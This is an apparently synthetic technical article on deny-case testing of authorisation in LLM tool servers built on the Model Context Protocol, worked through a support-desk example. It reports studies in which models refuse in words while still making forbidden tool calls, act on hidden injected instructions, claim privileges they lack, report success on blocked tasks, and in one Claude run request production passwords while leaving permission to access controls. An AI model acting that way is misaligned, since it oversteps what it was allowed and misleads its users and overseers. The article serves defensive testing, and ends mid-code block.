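# Deny-Case Testing for Authorisation in LLM Tools

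## What is a deny-case test?

A deny-case test makes a call on behalf of someone who has no right to make it. The test passes only if the system refuses the call and, where the call could have changed something, nothing has changed. Most tests of access control, the part of a computer system that determines who may do what, check that someone who holds a permission can perform the permitted action. The idea of deny-case testing is older than language models. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends listing every feature of an application against every role in a spreadsheet, which its *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* calls an authorisation matrix, and testing the combinations automatically at each release.

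Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text. Developers extend them with tools, which are functions that a program runs when the model outputs a request for them, such as reading a record or issuing a refund. A tool is write-capable if it can change stored data or cause an effect outside the system, regardless of its description. If a model can request refunds, the rules about who may order them must also apply to the model's calls.

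### A support desk with six tools

Suppose several client organisations, each with its own staff, tickets and invoices, share one support-desk system. The system includes an LLM assistant that can call six tools. Two of them, `search_tickets` and `read_invoice`, only read data. The other four are write-capable: `reply_ticket` sends a message to a customer, `issue_refund` pays money back, `change_role` changes what a staff member may do, and `delete_ticket` removes a ticket. Each staff member has one of four roles.

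| Role | `search_tickets` (read) | `read_invoice` (read) | `reply_ticket` (write) | `issue_refund` (write) | `change_role` (write) | `delete_ticket` (write) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer | allow | deny | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| Support agent | allow | deny | allow | deny | deny | deny |
| Billing manager | allow | allow | deny | allow | deny | deny |
| Administrator | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow |

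Of the 24 cells, 12 allow the call and 12 deny it. Ten of the denials concern write-capable tools; the other two stop the viewer and the support agent from reading invoices. The roles do not form a hierarchy. A billing manager can move money but may not reply to a ticket, so code that ranks the roles and requires "support agent or above" would get that cell wrong.

### How a call reaches the database

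Vera, a viewer, logs in with her own password, so the application has a verified record of who she is. She types "refund invoice 318" into the assistant. The application uses its own account with the model provider to send the model her message, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model has no credentials for the support desk. It returns structured text containing the name of a tool, `issue_refund`, and its arguments (an invoice number and an amount).

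The application's client component turns that text into a request and sends it to the tool server, the program that contains the tools' code. The client attaches an access token, a string that represents Vera and what she has agreed to let the application do. A separate authorisation server issues this token. The tool server checks the token and runs `issue_refund`, which writes to the database. The result goes back through the client to the model, which writes an answer for Vera.

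At the last step, many tool servers connect to the database under a single account of their own. That account must be able to write refunds because billing managers need them. A refund made on Vera's behalf therefore reaches the database under the same account name as one made for a billing manager. Unless the developers pass the caller's identity on for the database to check, the tool server is the last place where code can tell the two apart. This makes it the natural place for an enforcement point, the code that allows or blocks a call according to an authorisation decision.

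An agent that runs overnight, without a user like Vera, may hold its own token and make calls on its own authority. Even when a user is present, the developers may want to give the agent fewer rights than the person. The tool-server guide for OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation system, recommends recording the agent as a separate party so that its access can be limited or revoked independently.

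### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting clients to tool servers. When its maintainers released the current version on 28 July 2026, they counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), the first version, from November 2024, had no authorisation framework. The March 2025 revision added one based on OAuth 2.1, a scheme that lets an application act for a user without holding the user's password.

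The Model Context Protocol's current rules, *Authorization* (2026), still make authorisation optional. A server that supports it over HTTP should follow the specification. A local server that communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from the environment, the settings in force when the program starts. Over HTTP, the client must attach its token to every request. The server must verify that the token was meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any others. Status code 401 means that the token is missing or invalid, 403 that it has insufficient permissions, and 400 that the authorisation request is malformed. Permissions take the form of scopes, which are short labels such as `files:write`.

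A scope of that kind doesn't specify whose files it covers. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to "implement proper access controls" but leaves the developer to decide what those controls are, including which staff may call which tools. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which the application keeps the full conversation and the server receives only the context it needs. The server therefore has to allow or refuse Vera's call based on her token, the tool's name, the arguments and its own records.

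A server may leave `issue_refund` off the list of tools it offers Vera's assistant, but this does not prevent anyone from calling it. An MCP server accepts requests from any client that can send them, according to *MCP server vulnerabilities* by the security firm PortSwigger. A deny-case test therefore has to call the tool by name even when it is missing from the caller's list. This is easy in the July 2026 version because every request is now self-contained, so a tester can send one HTTP request with Vera's token and needs neither a model nor an earlier exchange. Tools can also carry annotations that describe their behaviour, but under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients must distrust these unless the server is a trusted one. The "read" and "write" labels in the matrix above should therefore be based on what the code does.

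### Authentication, authorisation and default deny

Authentication establishes who is calling. Authorisation establishes whether that caller is approved for the requested action, according to the definition that OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* takes from NIST, the US standards institute. Vera's token is genuine, so she passes authentication, but she should fail authorisation.

The matrix is an example of role-based access control, in which people get permissions through the roles they hold. Attribute-based access control bases decisions on a wider set of facts about the caller, the object and the circumstances. For example, the rule "A billing manager may refund an invoice of her own organisation while her account is active" combines a role with other attributes. OWASP generally prefers attributes, or recorded relationships between people and objects, to roles alone, partly because roles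 are poorly suited to decisions about single objects and to separate organisations that share one system, both of which the support desk has to handle.

Under default deny, a system refuses any request that no rule explicitly permits. If a developer adds a seventh tool, `export_customers`, and forgets to write a rule for it, a default-deny server refuses every call to it, even from administrators, until somebody notices. With default allow, viewers could export the customer list, and probably nobody would complain. Default deny also gives the tester an expected result for combinations that nobody thought to write down.

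### The confused deputy

The change of credentials at the tool server recreates a problem that *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes. The events took place about eleven years before the paper at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics in its home directory, so the staff had given it a licence to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence to write there, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

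The compiler acted on authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence on its home directory, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Hardy found no fault with the code that wrote the output. A tool server is in the same position. Its database account corresponds to the licence, and the invoice number in Vera's request corresponds to the file name. If the server checks only whether the database will accept the write, Vera gets her refund.

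Hardy's remedy was the capability: a reference that identifies a file and at the same time carries the permission to use it. Identifiers in tool calls do not work that way, since anyone can type 318. The Model Context Protocol specification makes the point about handles, the strings that a server returns so that later calls can refer back to, say, a shopping basket. A handle is "a name, not a capability", and a server that authenticates its callers should check their authorisation against it on every call. (In the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, "confused deputy" has a narrower sense. There it refers to an attack on servers that relay calls to another company's service under one shared client identity, in which the attacker exploits a consent that the user gave earlier.)

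### Missing checks on functions and on objects

If Vera sends `issue_refund` and the server runs it, the server lacks a check on the function, because no code compared her role with the tool. *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization*, an entry in a well-known list of weaknesses in web interfaces, covers this case. It describes attackers who work out the names of hidden administrative functions and call them directly.

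Bruno is a billing manager, and he may call `read_invoice`. He sends it the number of an invoice that belongs to another organisation, and the server returns the invoice. The function check worked correctly, since billing managers may read invoices, but the server has no object check to test whether Bruno may read this particular one. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* defines the attack as only replacing the identifier of one's own object with that of somebody else's.

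The two checks tend to happen in different places, so a system can have one without the other. A function check needs only the caller and the name of the tool. Since July 2026, MCP requests over HTTP carry the tool's name in a header, and the Model Context Protocol project advertises this as a way for gateways, programs that receive requests before the server does, to authorise calls without reading their contents. The simplified model in the OpenFGA guide checks whether this user may call this tool. Neither uses the invoice number. To refuse Bruno, some code has to look up who owns the invoice, and that usually happens inside the tool, where each developer must remember to do it. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent software, tells operators to check ownership against the caller's identity on their own side at every call.

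### The definition

A deny case has four inputs: an identity *i*, a tool *t*, arguments *a* and a starting state *s*, chosen so that the access rules deny the call. Running it yields a response *r* and a final state *s′*. The case passes only if both of these assertions hold:

1. Refusal: *r* is an authorisation refusal from an enforcement point.
2. No change: *s′* equals *s* in everything the tool could have altered, and the call has had no outside effect, such as a payment or an email.

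A log entry that records the refusal does not count as a change. In Vera's case, *i* is a viewer with an active account, *t* is `issue_refund`, *a* is invoice 318 and an amount of 40 euros, and in *s* the invoice exists, belongs to her organisation, and has a payment against it but no refund. The starting state matters because, if somebody had already refunded invoice 318, a server with no access control might still refuse Vera's request, and the test would pass for the wrong reason.

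Either assertion can fail while the other holds. A server may pay the refund before checking the role, then return a correct 403 after the money has gone. A test that checks only the response misses this, and the sample test in OWASP's guide to automation checks only the response code. Alternatively, the server may report success while the database looks unchanged, perhaps because the refund is waiting in a queue. For a read-only tool, the test depends almost entirely on the first assertion, which must cover the response body as well as the code, because a 403 that includes the invoice still leaks it. The refusal must also come from the system. If the model only declines in words, the server hasn't been tested, and models sometimes decline in words but make the call anyway.

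Each deny case has a matching allow case, in which an authorised identity makes the same call from the same state and must succeed. Without the allow case, a broken server that refuses everyone would pass.

### Why functional tests miss it

An ordinary functional test checks that a feature works, so its author picks a user who is allowed to use it. At the support desk, the administrator is the convenient choice, because that role can call all six tools. Suppose `issue_refund` begins with a line that rejects callers without the right role. The administrator has the right role, so the test still passes if a developer later deletes the line. Testing all 12 allowed cells does not help, because a server with no access control would pass all 12. To detect the deletion, a test must make a call that the line should reject.

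Such losses happen during normal development. OWASP attributes most authorisation problems to releases that add or modify features without anyone working out the effect on permissions. Losses can also happen without a code change. In Hardy's account, the compiler's output routine was correct until the staff granted the licence.

### From 24 cells to 144 combinations

The matrix omits two facts that the server must check. The first is whether the record belongs to the caller's organisation or another one. The second is whether the caller's account and role are still valid. The account may be suspended, or an administrator may have revoked the role after the authorisation server issued the token, in which case the token still carries it. OWASP allows for data as a third dimension beside feature and role, but its sample test uses the same message number in every call, so it never varies the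 data.

Four roles, six tools, two organisations and three account states give 4 × 6 × 2 × 3 = 144 combinations. The rules permit only the original 12, each with the caller's own organisation and an active account. The other 132 are candidate deny cases, and 90 of them involve write-capable tools.

A server might check only whether the role in the token is allowed to use the tool. It would correctly refuse the 12 denied cells of the matrix in all six variants, or 72 combinations, but wrongly accept the other 60 combinations that should be denied. In 12 of these only the organisation is wrong, in 24 only the account state, and in 24 both. The server would still pass a suite that runs only the 24 cells of the matrix with active accounts and the caller's own records.

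## Is it enough that the model refuses?

Suppose a tester logs in as Vera, types "refund invoice 318", and the assistant replies that it can't issue refunds for her. The database shows no refund. The tester still can't record a pass, because a server with no access control would give the same result if the model never sent it a call.

The request can stop at six places between the chat window and the payment. The model can decline in words or produce no tool call; both are model refusals. The server can leave `issue_refund` off the list of tools it offers for Vera's token. If a call goes out, it may still fail at a gateway, at the tool's handler (the tool server code that runs when the tool is called) or at the downstream service that holds the data or moves the money. These last three are system denials, because an enforcement point received the call and rejected it.

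| Where the request stops | What a test can assert | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The model's words | The reply declines the refund | Whether the model also sent the call |
| The model's choice not to call | The model's output contains no call to `issue_refund` | Whether anything would have stopped a call |
| The tool list | The list for Vera's token omits `issue_refund` | Whether the server runs the tool for a caller who names it anyway |
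| The gateway | A request with Vera's token gets a refusal and never reaches the server | Checks on single records, and routes that avoid the gateway |
| The handler | A request sent straight to the server gets a refusal and changes nothing | Other tools or programs that reach the same data |
| The downstream service | The database or payment provider rejects a write made for Vera | Whether the handler did something else first, such as sending an email |

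Only a system denial satisfies the refusal assertion in the definition of a deny case.

### What the model writes and what it calls

In a single turn, a model can produce text for the user and a tool call for the program to run, and nothing in the software forces the two to agree. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often the text and the call disagree. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law, and asked for things that the field's rules forbid, such as patient records. Each field had seven forbidden requests, most of them using jailbreaks (wording meant to make a model ignore its restrictions), and two legitimate requests as controls.

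The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, came in three versions. One was neutral, one told the model to verify authorisation before calling a tool, and one encouraged it to call tools proactively. Every test ran under three conditions: no monitoring, silent monitoring, and a rule engine that blocked forbidden calls. Two phrasings and three repetitions brought the total to 17,420 usable results, collected over two days in February 2026 for about 120 dollars.

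Fixed rules determined whether a call was forbidden, and a pattern match on the last message determined whether the model had refused. Each interaction falls into one of four categories. The percentages below are for GPT-5.2 on the forbidden requests.

| Outcome | Forbidden call attempted? | Last message | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | Any | 31% | 73% | 16% |
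| Gap | Yes | Refuses and discloses no personal data | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Leak | Yes | Discloses personal data | 46% | 19% | 54% |
| Other unsafe | Yes | Neither refuses nor discloses | 2% | 1% | 2% |

Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in text and disclosed nothing in 266 interactions, but in 211 of those (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. The rate was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34% and 53% for Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7. The safety prompt lowered the range to 1% to 31%, but 219 such cases remained across the six models.

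Because the last message comes after the calls, some of these models may have fetched the data, detected the problem and left the data out of the reply. That would be a partial success for a read tool, but refusing after a call to `issue_refund` would be useless because the money would already have been sent.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared how models handled the same request in separate runs, with and without tools. Their 2,304 prompts, half harmful and half benign, come in groups of three: a plain chat message, an ordinary request with tools available, and a request with tools plus pressure or jailbreak-style wording. They tested five open-weight (publicly downloadable) models: Qwen3-14B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-70B, Command R 7B and Gemma 3 27B. For each model, they took the harmful requests it had refused in chat and counted how often it made an unsafe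 call once it had tools. With ordinary wording, the rate of unsafe calls ranged from 10% for Command R to 52% for Qwen, and Qwen's rate rose to 66% with pressure or jailbreak-style wording. Yet Qwen had refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat, almost the highest rate of the five, so a buyer who compared chat refusals would have ranked it near the top.

Part of that gap may come from wording, because the prompts for the tool runs also named the tools to use. But *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found the same disagreement using plain harmful requests and one web-retrieval tool. When seven smaller open-weight models called the tool for a harmful request, 33.6% of the calls came with a written refusal in the same turn.

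All three studies used requests that look wrong on their face. "Refund invoice 318" looks ordinary because billing managers routinely make such requests, though Vera is not allowed to. Unless the application gives the model Vera's role, the model has no basis for declining. Model refusal is therefore probably a weaker barrier for ordinary authorisation than these figures suggest.

### Compliant calls with alarming text

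Replies can also mislead a tester in the other direction. In *HALLPERM*, a paper for the 2026 summer symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Alam, Ahad and colleagues gave models six tools. Five of the tool descriptions omitted risky parameters that the server would accept. For instance, a file tool had undocumented `delete` and `sudo` switches. The prompts asked for things that needed the omitted parameters, such as running code outside its sandbox, the isolated environment that normally contains it.

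The models sent a risky undocumented parameter in six of 768 runs (0.78%). In 65.95% of runs, their text stated or implied that they had a privilege they did not have. For example, Llama-3.1-8B sent an ordinary call to `run_code`, and its text stated that the code would execute outside the sandbox, although a real server would have run it inside.

The 66% figure is hard to generalise to normal use. The prompts often asked for the privileged action outright, one of the two system prompts told the model to try its best even without the documented capability, and the scoring combined a list of suspicious phrases with another model's judgement. The tools were also not connected to a real server. Still, a deny-case test that searched replies for claims of privilege would have flagged hundreds of calls that stayed within the documented parameters.

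The six calls matter more for a test suite. A person writing requests by hand can add `delete=true` every time, so the deny cases for a tool should include parameters that its handler accepts but its description omits.

The sixteen models in that paper were Llama 3.2 3B and 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 3 14B, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash. Developers have since released newer models than any tested in these studies. For example, Gupta and colleagues graded their results with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to what a current model will do, and a team that needs a rate should measure its own model with its own prompts.

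### A model that makes no call

Tool calls are easier to judge than prose. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) describes compliance in the tool channel as "a discrete event that can be checked directly". The absence of a call is harder to interpret. The model may have judged the request improper, but it may also have asked for the refund amount, misunderstood the request, or replied that it has no refund tool. The paper counts a response as a refusal only if the model declines because the action is harmful or disallowed, not if it merely cites a missing tool.

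Much of the models' apparent caution comes from rarely calling tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had by far the best safe score in *Mind the GAP* under the neutral prompt, 80% against 21% to 33% for the others, but it called no tools in 74% of interactions under that prompt. Among interactions with at least one tool call, the safe share fell to between 11% and 24% for all six models. Similarly, Command R looked safest in Gupta and colleagues' tests because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe.

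Now suppose a developer deletes the role check from `issue_refund`. The tester sends Vera's request through the assistant again, the model again makes no call, and the test still passes. The check never ran in the first test, so removing it could not affect the result. If the model makes no call in three out of four runs, those three runs may pass, but they give no information about the enforcement point.

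The missing check begins to matter when something makes the model more likely to call the tool, such as a new system prompt or a switch to another model. GPT-5.2's safe share was 73% with the safety prompt and 16% with the tool-encouraging one. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models in which instructions hidden in the material they read told them to take an unauthorised action. On average, the 15 flagship models attempted it in 19% of trials and the 12 cheaper models in 60%. A support desk that moves to a cheaper model to save money could lose its only barrier, the model's refusal, without any change to the server.

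Better training might narrow the gap. Nawal and colleagues trained seven models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no tool calls in the training data. Harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 percentage points in three models that kept nearly all their legitimate calls. The other four lost some or all of their legitimate tool use or produced garbled output. They tried only one training recipe, once per model. But even a model that never made a forbidden call would leave the server exposed to requests from other clients.

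The suite therefore has to send the call itself. A direct HTTP request with Vera's token tests the gateway and the server, but not any check inside the assistant application. To test that check, the tester can replace the model with a stub that always returns the same call to `issue_refund`, and let the application process it as usual. If the stubbed call is denied but the direct request succeeds, the check only covers calls made through this assistant.

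### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server may vary its tool list according to the authorisation in the request, so a test can fetch the list with Vera's token and assert that `issue_refund` is missing. A shorter list gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake, but clients may cache an old one. The specification's example lets a cached list last five minutes, so a billing manager who has just lost the role could still see the refund tool until it expires.

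Some servers deliberately keep hidden tools callable. Rust package documentation on Docs.rs describes an MCP server with a general-purpose tool, `ctx_call`, that lets a client call any registered tool "even when that tool isn't advertised". The server also checks role and workflow on each call, and a deny case would have to test those checks both through `ctx_call` and directly. OpenFGA recommends filtering the tool list for each user, then verifying access again when the call arrives.

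Mellafe Zuvic calls the first step capability gating, the choice of which tools an agent can use. Per-call authorisation decides whether a particular call may proceed, given its argument values, the caller and the session. At the support desk, capability gating puts `issue_refund` on the tool list for Bruno, the billing manager, and per-call authorisation decides whether he may refund 40 euros on invoice 318.

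The June 2026 audit examined the public code of three toolkits for connecting models to tools: LangChain (with LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. It looked for code that, by default, checks the argument values in a model's call against a policy before the tool runs and blocks the call if the check fails. All three toolkits had capability gating, but none had this check.

- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually validate the form of the input, and run the tool.
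- LlamaIndex confirms that a tool of that name exists and calls it with the model's arguments.
- The Stripe toolkit limits the permitted actions and relies on the scope of the Stripe key, then forwards the amount, customer and payment reference that the model supplied.

Checking the input's format does not help here, because an attacker's account number has the same format as anyone else's. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that called for changing the payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of agents that hand tasks to other agents, independently reached the same conclusion about LangChain's and LangGraph's defaults.

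These findings concern defaults, and developers can add an approval step or their own check. Mellafe Zuvic reports no specific vulnerability in the toolkits and did not examine Stripe's remote server. Given the audit, installing one of these toolkits is no reason for a tester to skip the deny cases.

### What the ScopeGate results show

Mellafe Zuvic also built a gate, ScopeGate, that checks each call before the tool runs. It refuses a call if the policy does not list the tool, an argument value is outside the approved set, an amount is outside the permitted range, or the call lacks a key to prevent accidental repetition where the policy requires one. It also refuses the call if an error occurs inside the gate. The operator writes the policy, and no model output may influence it.

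The gate refused the payout change that LangChain had applied. None of 48 hand-written evasion attempts got through, including those that used look-alike letters, invisible characters and altered tool names. An attacking model that received the reason for each refusal made 29 unauthorised attempts in 40 rounds, and none succeeded. Latam-GPT, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted for Latin America, attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and the gate stopped every attempt. In a control test, the gate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

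The 48 attempts had already exposed a fault in an earlier version. The rule refused any amount greater than the ceiling, but it let through NaN ("not a number"), a special numeric value for which every "greater than" comparison is false. A deny case with an odd amount revealed this fault, which ordinary use would be unlikely to do.

The numbers are small, and the same person wrote the gate and the 48 attempts. A more basic limit for the support desk is that the published algorithm reads only the anti-repetition key from the call's context. With a single policy, it would give Vera and Bruno the same answer, so the operator would have to load a separate policy for each role. The gate also protects only the calls that pass through it. Mellafe Zuvic tested it inside the application, where a direct request to the tool server would bypass it.

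### Gateways, handlers and downstream services

A gateway in front of the server covers every client that can reach the server only through it. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a gateway that determines which tools a caller may use from the caller's group membership. If the caller requests the description of any other tool, the gateway returns 404, as though the tool did not exist. If the caller tries to use that tool, the gateway determines the permitted set again and returns 403. A deny case that sends these requests directly can assert both status codes.

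A gateway of this kind makes only the function check, so it would pass Bruno's request for another organisation's invoice. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) makes the same point about payments, where a check on the tool's name accepts a transfer even when an attacker has changed the recipient.

The gateway can also stop a test request before it reaches the handler, just as a cautious model can stop one before it reaches the server. If Vera's request gets a 403 at the gateway, the role check in `issue_refund` never runs, so the test doesn't show whether the check works. To test the handler, the suite has to send the request from inside the network, bypassing the gateway. This is worth doing even if no outsider can take that route today, because internal scripts and overnight agents may take it.

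The order of calls can affect whether the handler refuses one. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,137 MCP servers and found that 2,846 (46.4%) lacked authorisation or reused an earlier approval for later calls, whoever made them. On a server that reuses approvals, Vera's refund might fail in the morning but succeed after Bruno has made one. A test suite that restarts the server before every test would miss this fault. At least one deny case per write-capable tool should therefore run on a server that has just completed the matching allow case.

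At the database, the usual difficulty is the shared account described earlier, which Huang and colleagues treat as the norm in MCP systems. A deny case for Vera can't pass there unless the developers forward her identity to the database. If they do, a tester can switch off the handler's check in a test copy and assert that the database still rejects the write.

The server's own account can still have limits. The Agentic AI Foundation cites a GitHub system in which the MCP server is read-only and a separate job with its own permissions handles writes. To test this limit, a tester attempts a write with the read-only server's credentials, and the test passes if the service rejects it. A pass shows that no caller can write through that server, but the separate job needs its own test.

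### Reasons to test the model as well

Model refusals are useful even when the server enforces permissions correctly. If the model's context shows that Vera can't issue refunds, the model can tell her at once whom to ask and avoid a call that would fail.

The model's behaviour after a denial also needs testing. Cartagena and Teixeira saw large differences between models, although they had not yet measured them systematically. Some stopped, some tried to reach the same result with other tools, and a few reported success on tasks that the rule engine had blocked. If the system denies a refund and the assistant tells Vera it is on its way, the money is protected but the assistant has misled the customer. A model test can return a denial, then assert that the reply reports it correctly and that the model does not try to get the same result through another tool.

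Models may also rely on the enforcement point. In one run, Claude recognised a jailbreak, resolved to follow security practice, and then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". It then requested four production passwords and keys. The rule engine blocked the requests, which would otherwise have succeeded. Across the benchmark, blocking did not detectably reduce forbidden attempts. The design could hardly have shown a reduction, because a model learned about the blocking only when it was denied, and by then the attempt had already been counted.

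Not calling a tool does not always keep information safe either. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B called the tool for only 8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67%, mostly using information from its training. Similarly, if an invoice is already in the support desk conversation, perhaps because a colleague pasted it into a ticket, the assistant can give Vera its contents without calling `read_invoice`. A deny case sent to the server can't detect that disclosure.

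Some decisions depend on facts that the access rules do not contain. Suppose Bruno asks the assistant to summarise a ticket in which the customer has written that the assistant should refund invoice 318 in full. The model calls `issue_refund` with Bruno's token. He is a billing manager, his account is active and the invoice belongs to his organisation, so every check in the matrix allows the refund, although he never asked for it. The right answer depends on which text caused the call, and Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SudoBench* that no access list can supply that information. An approved set of recipients like ScopeGate's helps when the legitimate recipients are few and known in advance. A desk that refunds any customer has no such set, so it has to rely on the model's judgement, on a person who confirms each refund, or on software that tracks where each argument came from.

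Model tests should also include legitimate requests, since an enforcement point can't make a call that the model wrongly fails to make. If the assistant refuses Bruno's own refund requests, no server-side test will reveal it. Model tests and server-side tests also need separate results. When Vera's request produces no tool call, the model test can record a refusal, but the deny case for `issue_refund` hasn't run until the suite sends the call itself.

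## How are deny cases built from real role definitions?

Vera's refund is easy to turn into a test because the matrix gives both her role and the right answer. But the matrix has only four roles, and a running support desk usually has more kinds of caller than its documentation lists. For example, a client organisation may have created its own role, somebody may be covering for a colleague for a day, and an agent may work through old tickets at night. To write deny cases for all of them, a tester has to start from the records the system itself uses.

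### What invented roles leave out

OWASP's *Test Role Definitions* tells the tester to list every role the system can assign, with its permissions, objects and constraints. It expects most systems to have at least a "user" and an "admin" role. In its example, four roles can all read customer records. The administrator has no limit, a manager sees only the records of one business unit, staff see only the customers a manager has assigned to them, and customers see only their own record. Many testers begin with two accounts, "user" and "admin", but a single "user" account could test at most one of those three limits.

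Careful tests can have the same gap. The file *rbac.rs* in rmcp_server_kit, a Rust library for building MCP servers, contains a role checker and its tests. The tests define their own four roles, attach a ready-made identity to each request, and confirm, for example, that a `viewer` gets a 403 for `resource_delete`. They test the checker well, but they don't test whether an operator's own configuration lets viewers delete things. They would also pass if the operator had never enabled the checker, which is off by default.

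Testing only a "user" and an "admin" also misses callers that people rarely think of as roles. A service account belongs to a program, so no one logs in as it and notices what it can do. Delegated agents with fewer rights than their users are easy to forget too. For suspended accounts and temporary grants, the correct decision depends on when the call arrives. OWASP's *Training Accounts (OTG IDENT 006)* adds guest and training accounts. Administrators often model these accounts on a business role, so they may have more access than a trainee needs.

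Research on language models has had a similar problem. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) criticises earlier studies for capturing the idea of restriction but not how access control works in practice. It also criticises one of them for relying on small, simplified data.

### From an export to a list of cases

The procedure has eight steps.

1. Export the roles and assignments. They may be in the identity provider (the system that holds accounts and logs people in), in a separate policy store, in the tool server's configuration, or spread over all of these. The export should include groups, direct grants, expiry times, explicit denials and the setting that turns enforcement on.
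2. Work out the effective permissions, meaning what each identity can do after inheritance, groups and exceptions. Expand wildcards into tool names, and settle conflicts by the system's own rule. In rmcp_server_kit, for instance, an explicit denial overrides an "allow everything" entry.
3. Fetch the tool inventory from the running server. Since July 2026 the list no longer varies by connection, according to the change list of the Model Context Protocol (2026), but it can still vary with the caller's authorisation. Ask with the most privileged token, bypass any client cache, and compare the answer with the tools registered in the code to catch any unlisted ones.
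4. Join the two. The policy may call a permission `refunds.create` where the server has `issue_refund`, so somebody has to write the mapping down.
5. Take the complement. If *I* is the set of identities, *T* the set of tools and *A* the set of allowed pairs, the denied pairs are *D* = (*I* × *T*) \ *A*.
6. Add the boundaries: another organisation's records, each account state, and any limit on an argument.
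7. Create a test account for each identity through the normal provisioning path.
8. Store the version of the export with every case.

Errors in the inputs to step 5 can cause missing tests or false failures. If the inventory lacks a tool, the generator writes no deny cases for it, and no test failure reveals the omission. If the export lacks a permission, the generator treats an entitled caller as out of scope, and the test fails against a correct server, which at least leads someone to investigate.

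Step 6 needs a case in which the limited argument is missing as well as one in which it has a forbidden value. In rmcp_server_kit's tests, the `deploy` role may act only on machines whose names begin with `web-` or `api-`. The library checks the machine only if the call includes a `host` argument; otherwise it checks only the role and the tool name. It refuses a `deploy` caller who sends `resource_run` for `db-prod-1`, but allows the same call with no host. Whether this does any harm depends on the handler, and the limit may be worthless if the handler falls back to a default machine.

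For step 7, the sample code in OWASP's automation guide creates a token directly from a login name and a role. This is quick, but the resulting identity has only the role the tester typed. A real new employee may also be added to an "all staff" group, which may have permissions nobody remembers granting. A test account created through the same invitation process or personnel feed as real accounts will inherit those permissions. The tester should then compare the account's effective permissions with the intended row of the matrix and treat any difference as a finding.

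The same path gives realistic account states. To test a suspended viewer, a tester can log in as an active one, keep the token, suspend the account through the administration screen and send the call with the old token. In *authorization testing*, a description of its service, the consultancy AppSec Labs asks clients for an account in every role, including a newly registered one where people can sign up themselves, and at least two accounts of equal privilege in different organisations. If a client can't supply an account for some role, the firm reports that part of the matrix as untested.

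### The support desk's export

Suppose the export from the support desk contains nine kinds of identity.

| Identity | Source of its permissions | Tools it may call | Tools denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer | Role | `search_tickets` | 5 |
| Support agent | Role | `search_tickets`, `reply_ticket` | 4 |
| Billing manager | Role | `search_tickets`, `read_invoice`, `issue_refund` | 3 |
| Administrator | Role | All six | 0 |
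| Refund auditor | Custom role made by one client organisation | `search_tickets`, `read_invoice` | 4 |
| Night agent | Service account with direct grants | `search_tickets`, `reply_ticket` | 4 |
| Priya | Two groups, one for support agents and one for billing managers | `search_tickets`, `reply_ticket`, `read_invoice`, `issue_refund` | 2 |
| Viewer covering on Friday | Viewer role and a temporary grant | `search_tickets`, `reply_ticket` | 4 |
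| Reporting agent acting for Bruno | The overlap between his permissions and the agent's | `search_tickets`, `read_invoice` | 4 |

The original matrix had 12 denied pairs, and this one has 30. Priya's row also shows why a tester should not borrow a colleague's account. Her colleagues know her as a support agent, so a tester might use her account to check that support agents can't issue refunds. The refund would correctly go through because she never left the finance group.

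With two organisations and three account states, the 54 pairs become 324 combinations. "Revoked" means that the identity has lost all its roles and grants. The rules permit 24 of the combinations, which leaves 300 deny cases before any are cut. The Friday grant adds at least two more, one call before it starts and one after it ends.

One generated case might look like this as a data record:

```yaml
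id: deny-0173
export: 2026-12-01T06:00Z, checksum 9f2c41
identity:
  account: test-auditor-a
  roles: [refund_auditor]
  organisation: org-a
  state: active
tool: issue_refund
arguments: {invoice: 318, amount: 40.00}
start_state: invoice 318 is org-a's, paid, not refunded
expected: deny
expected_from: "Audit staff never move money"
allow_case_account: test-billing-a
```

The test reads the record and runs both the deny case and its matching allow case:

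```
case = load("deny-0173")
restore(case.start_state)
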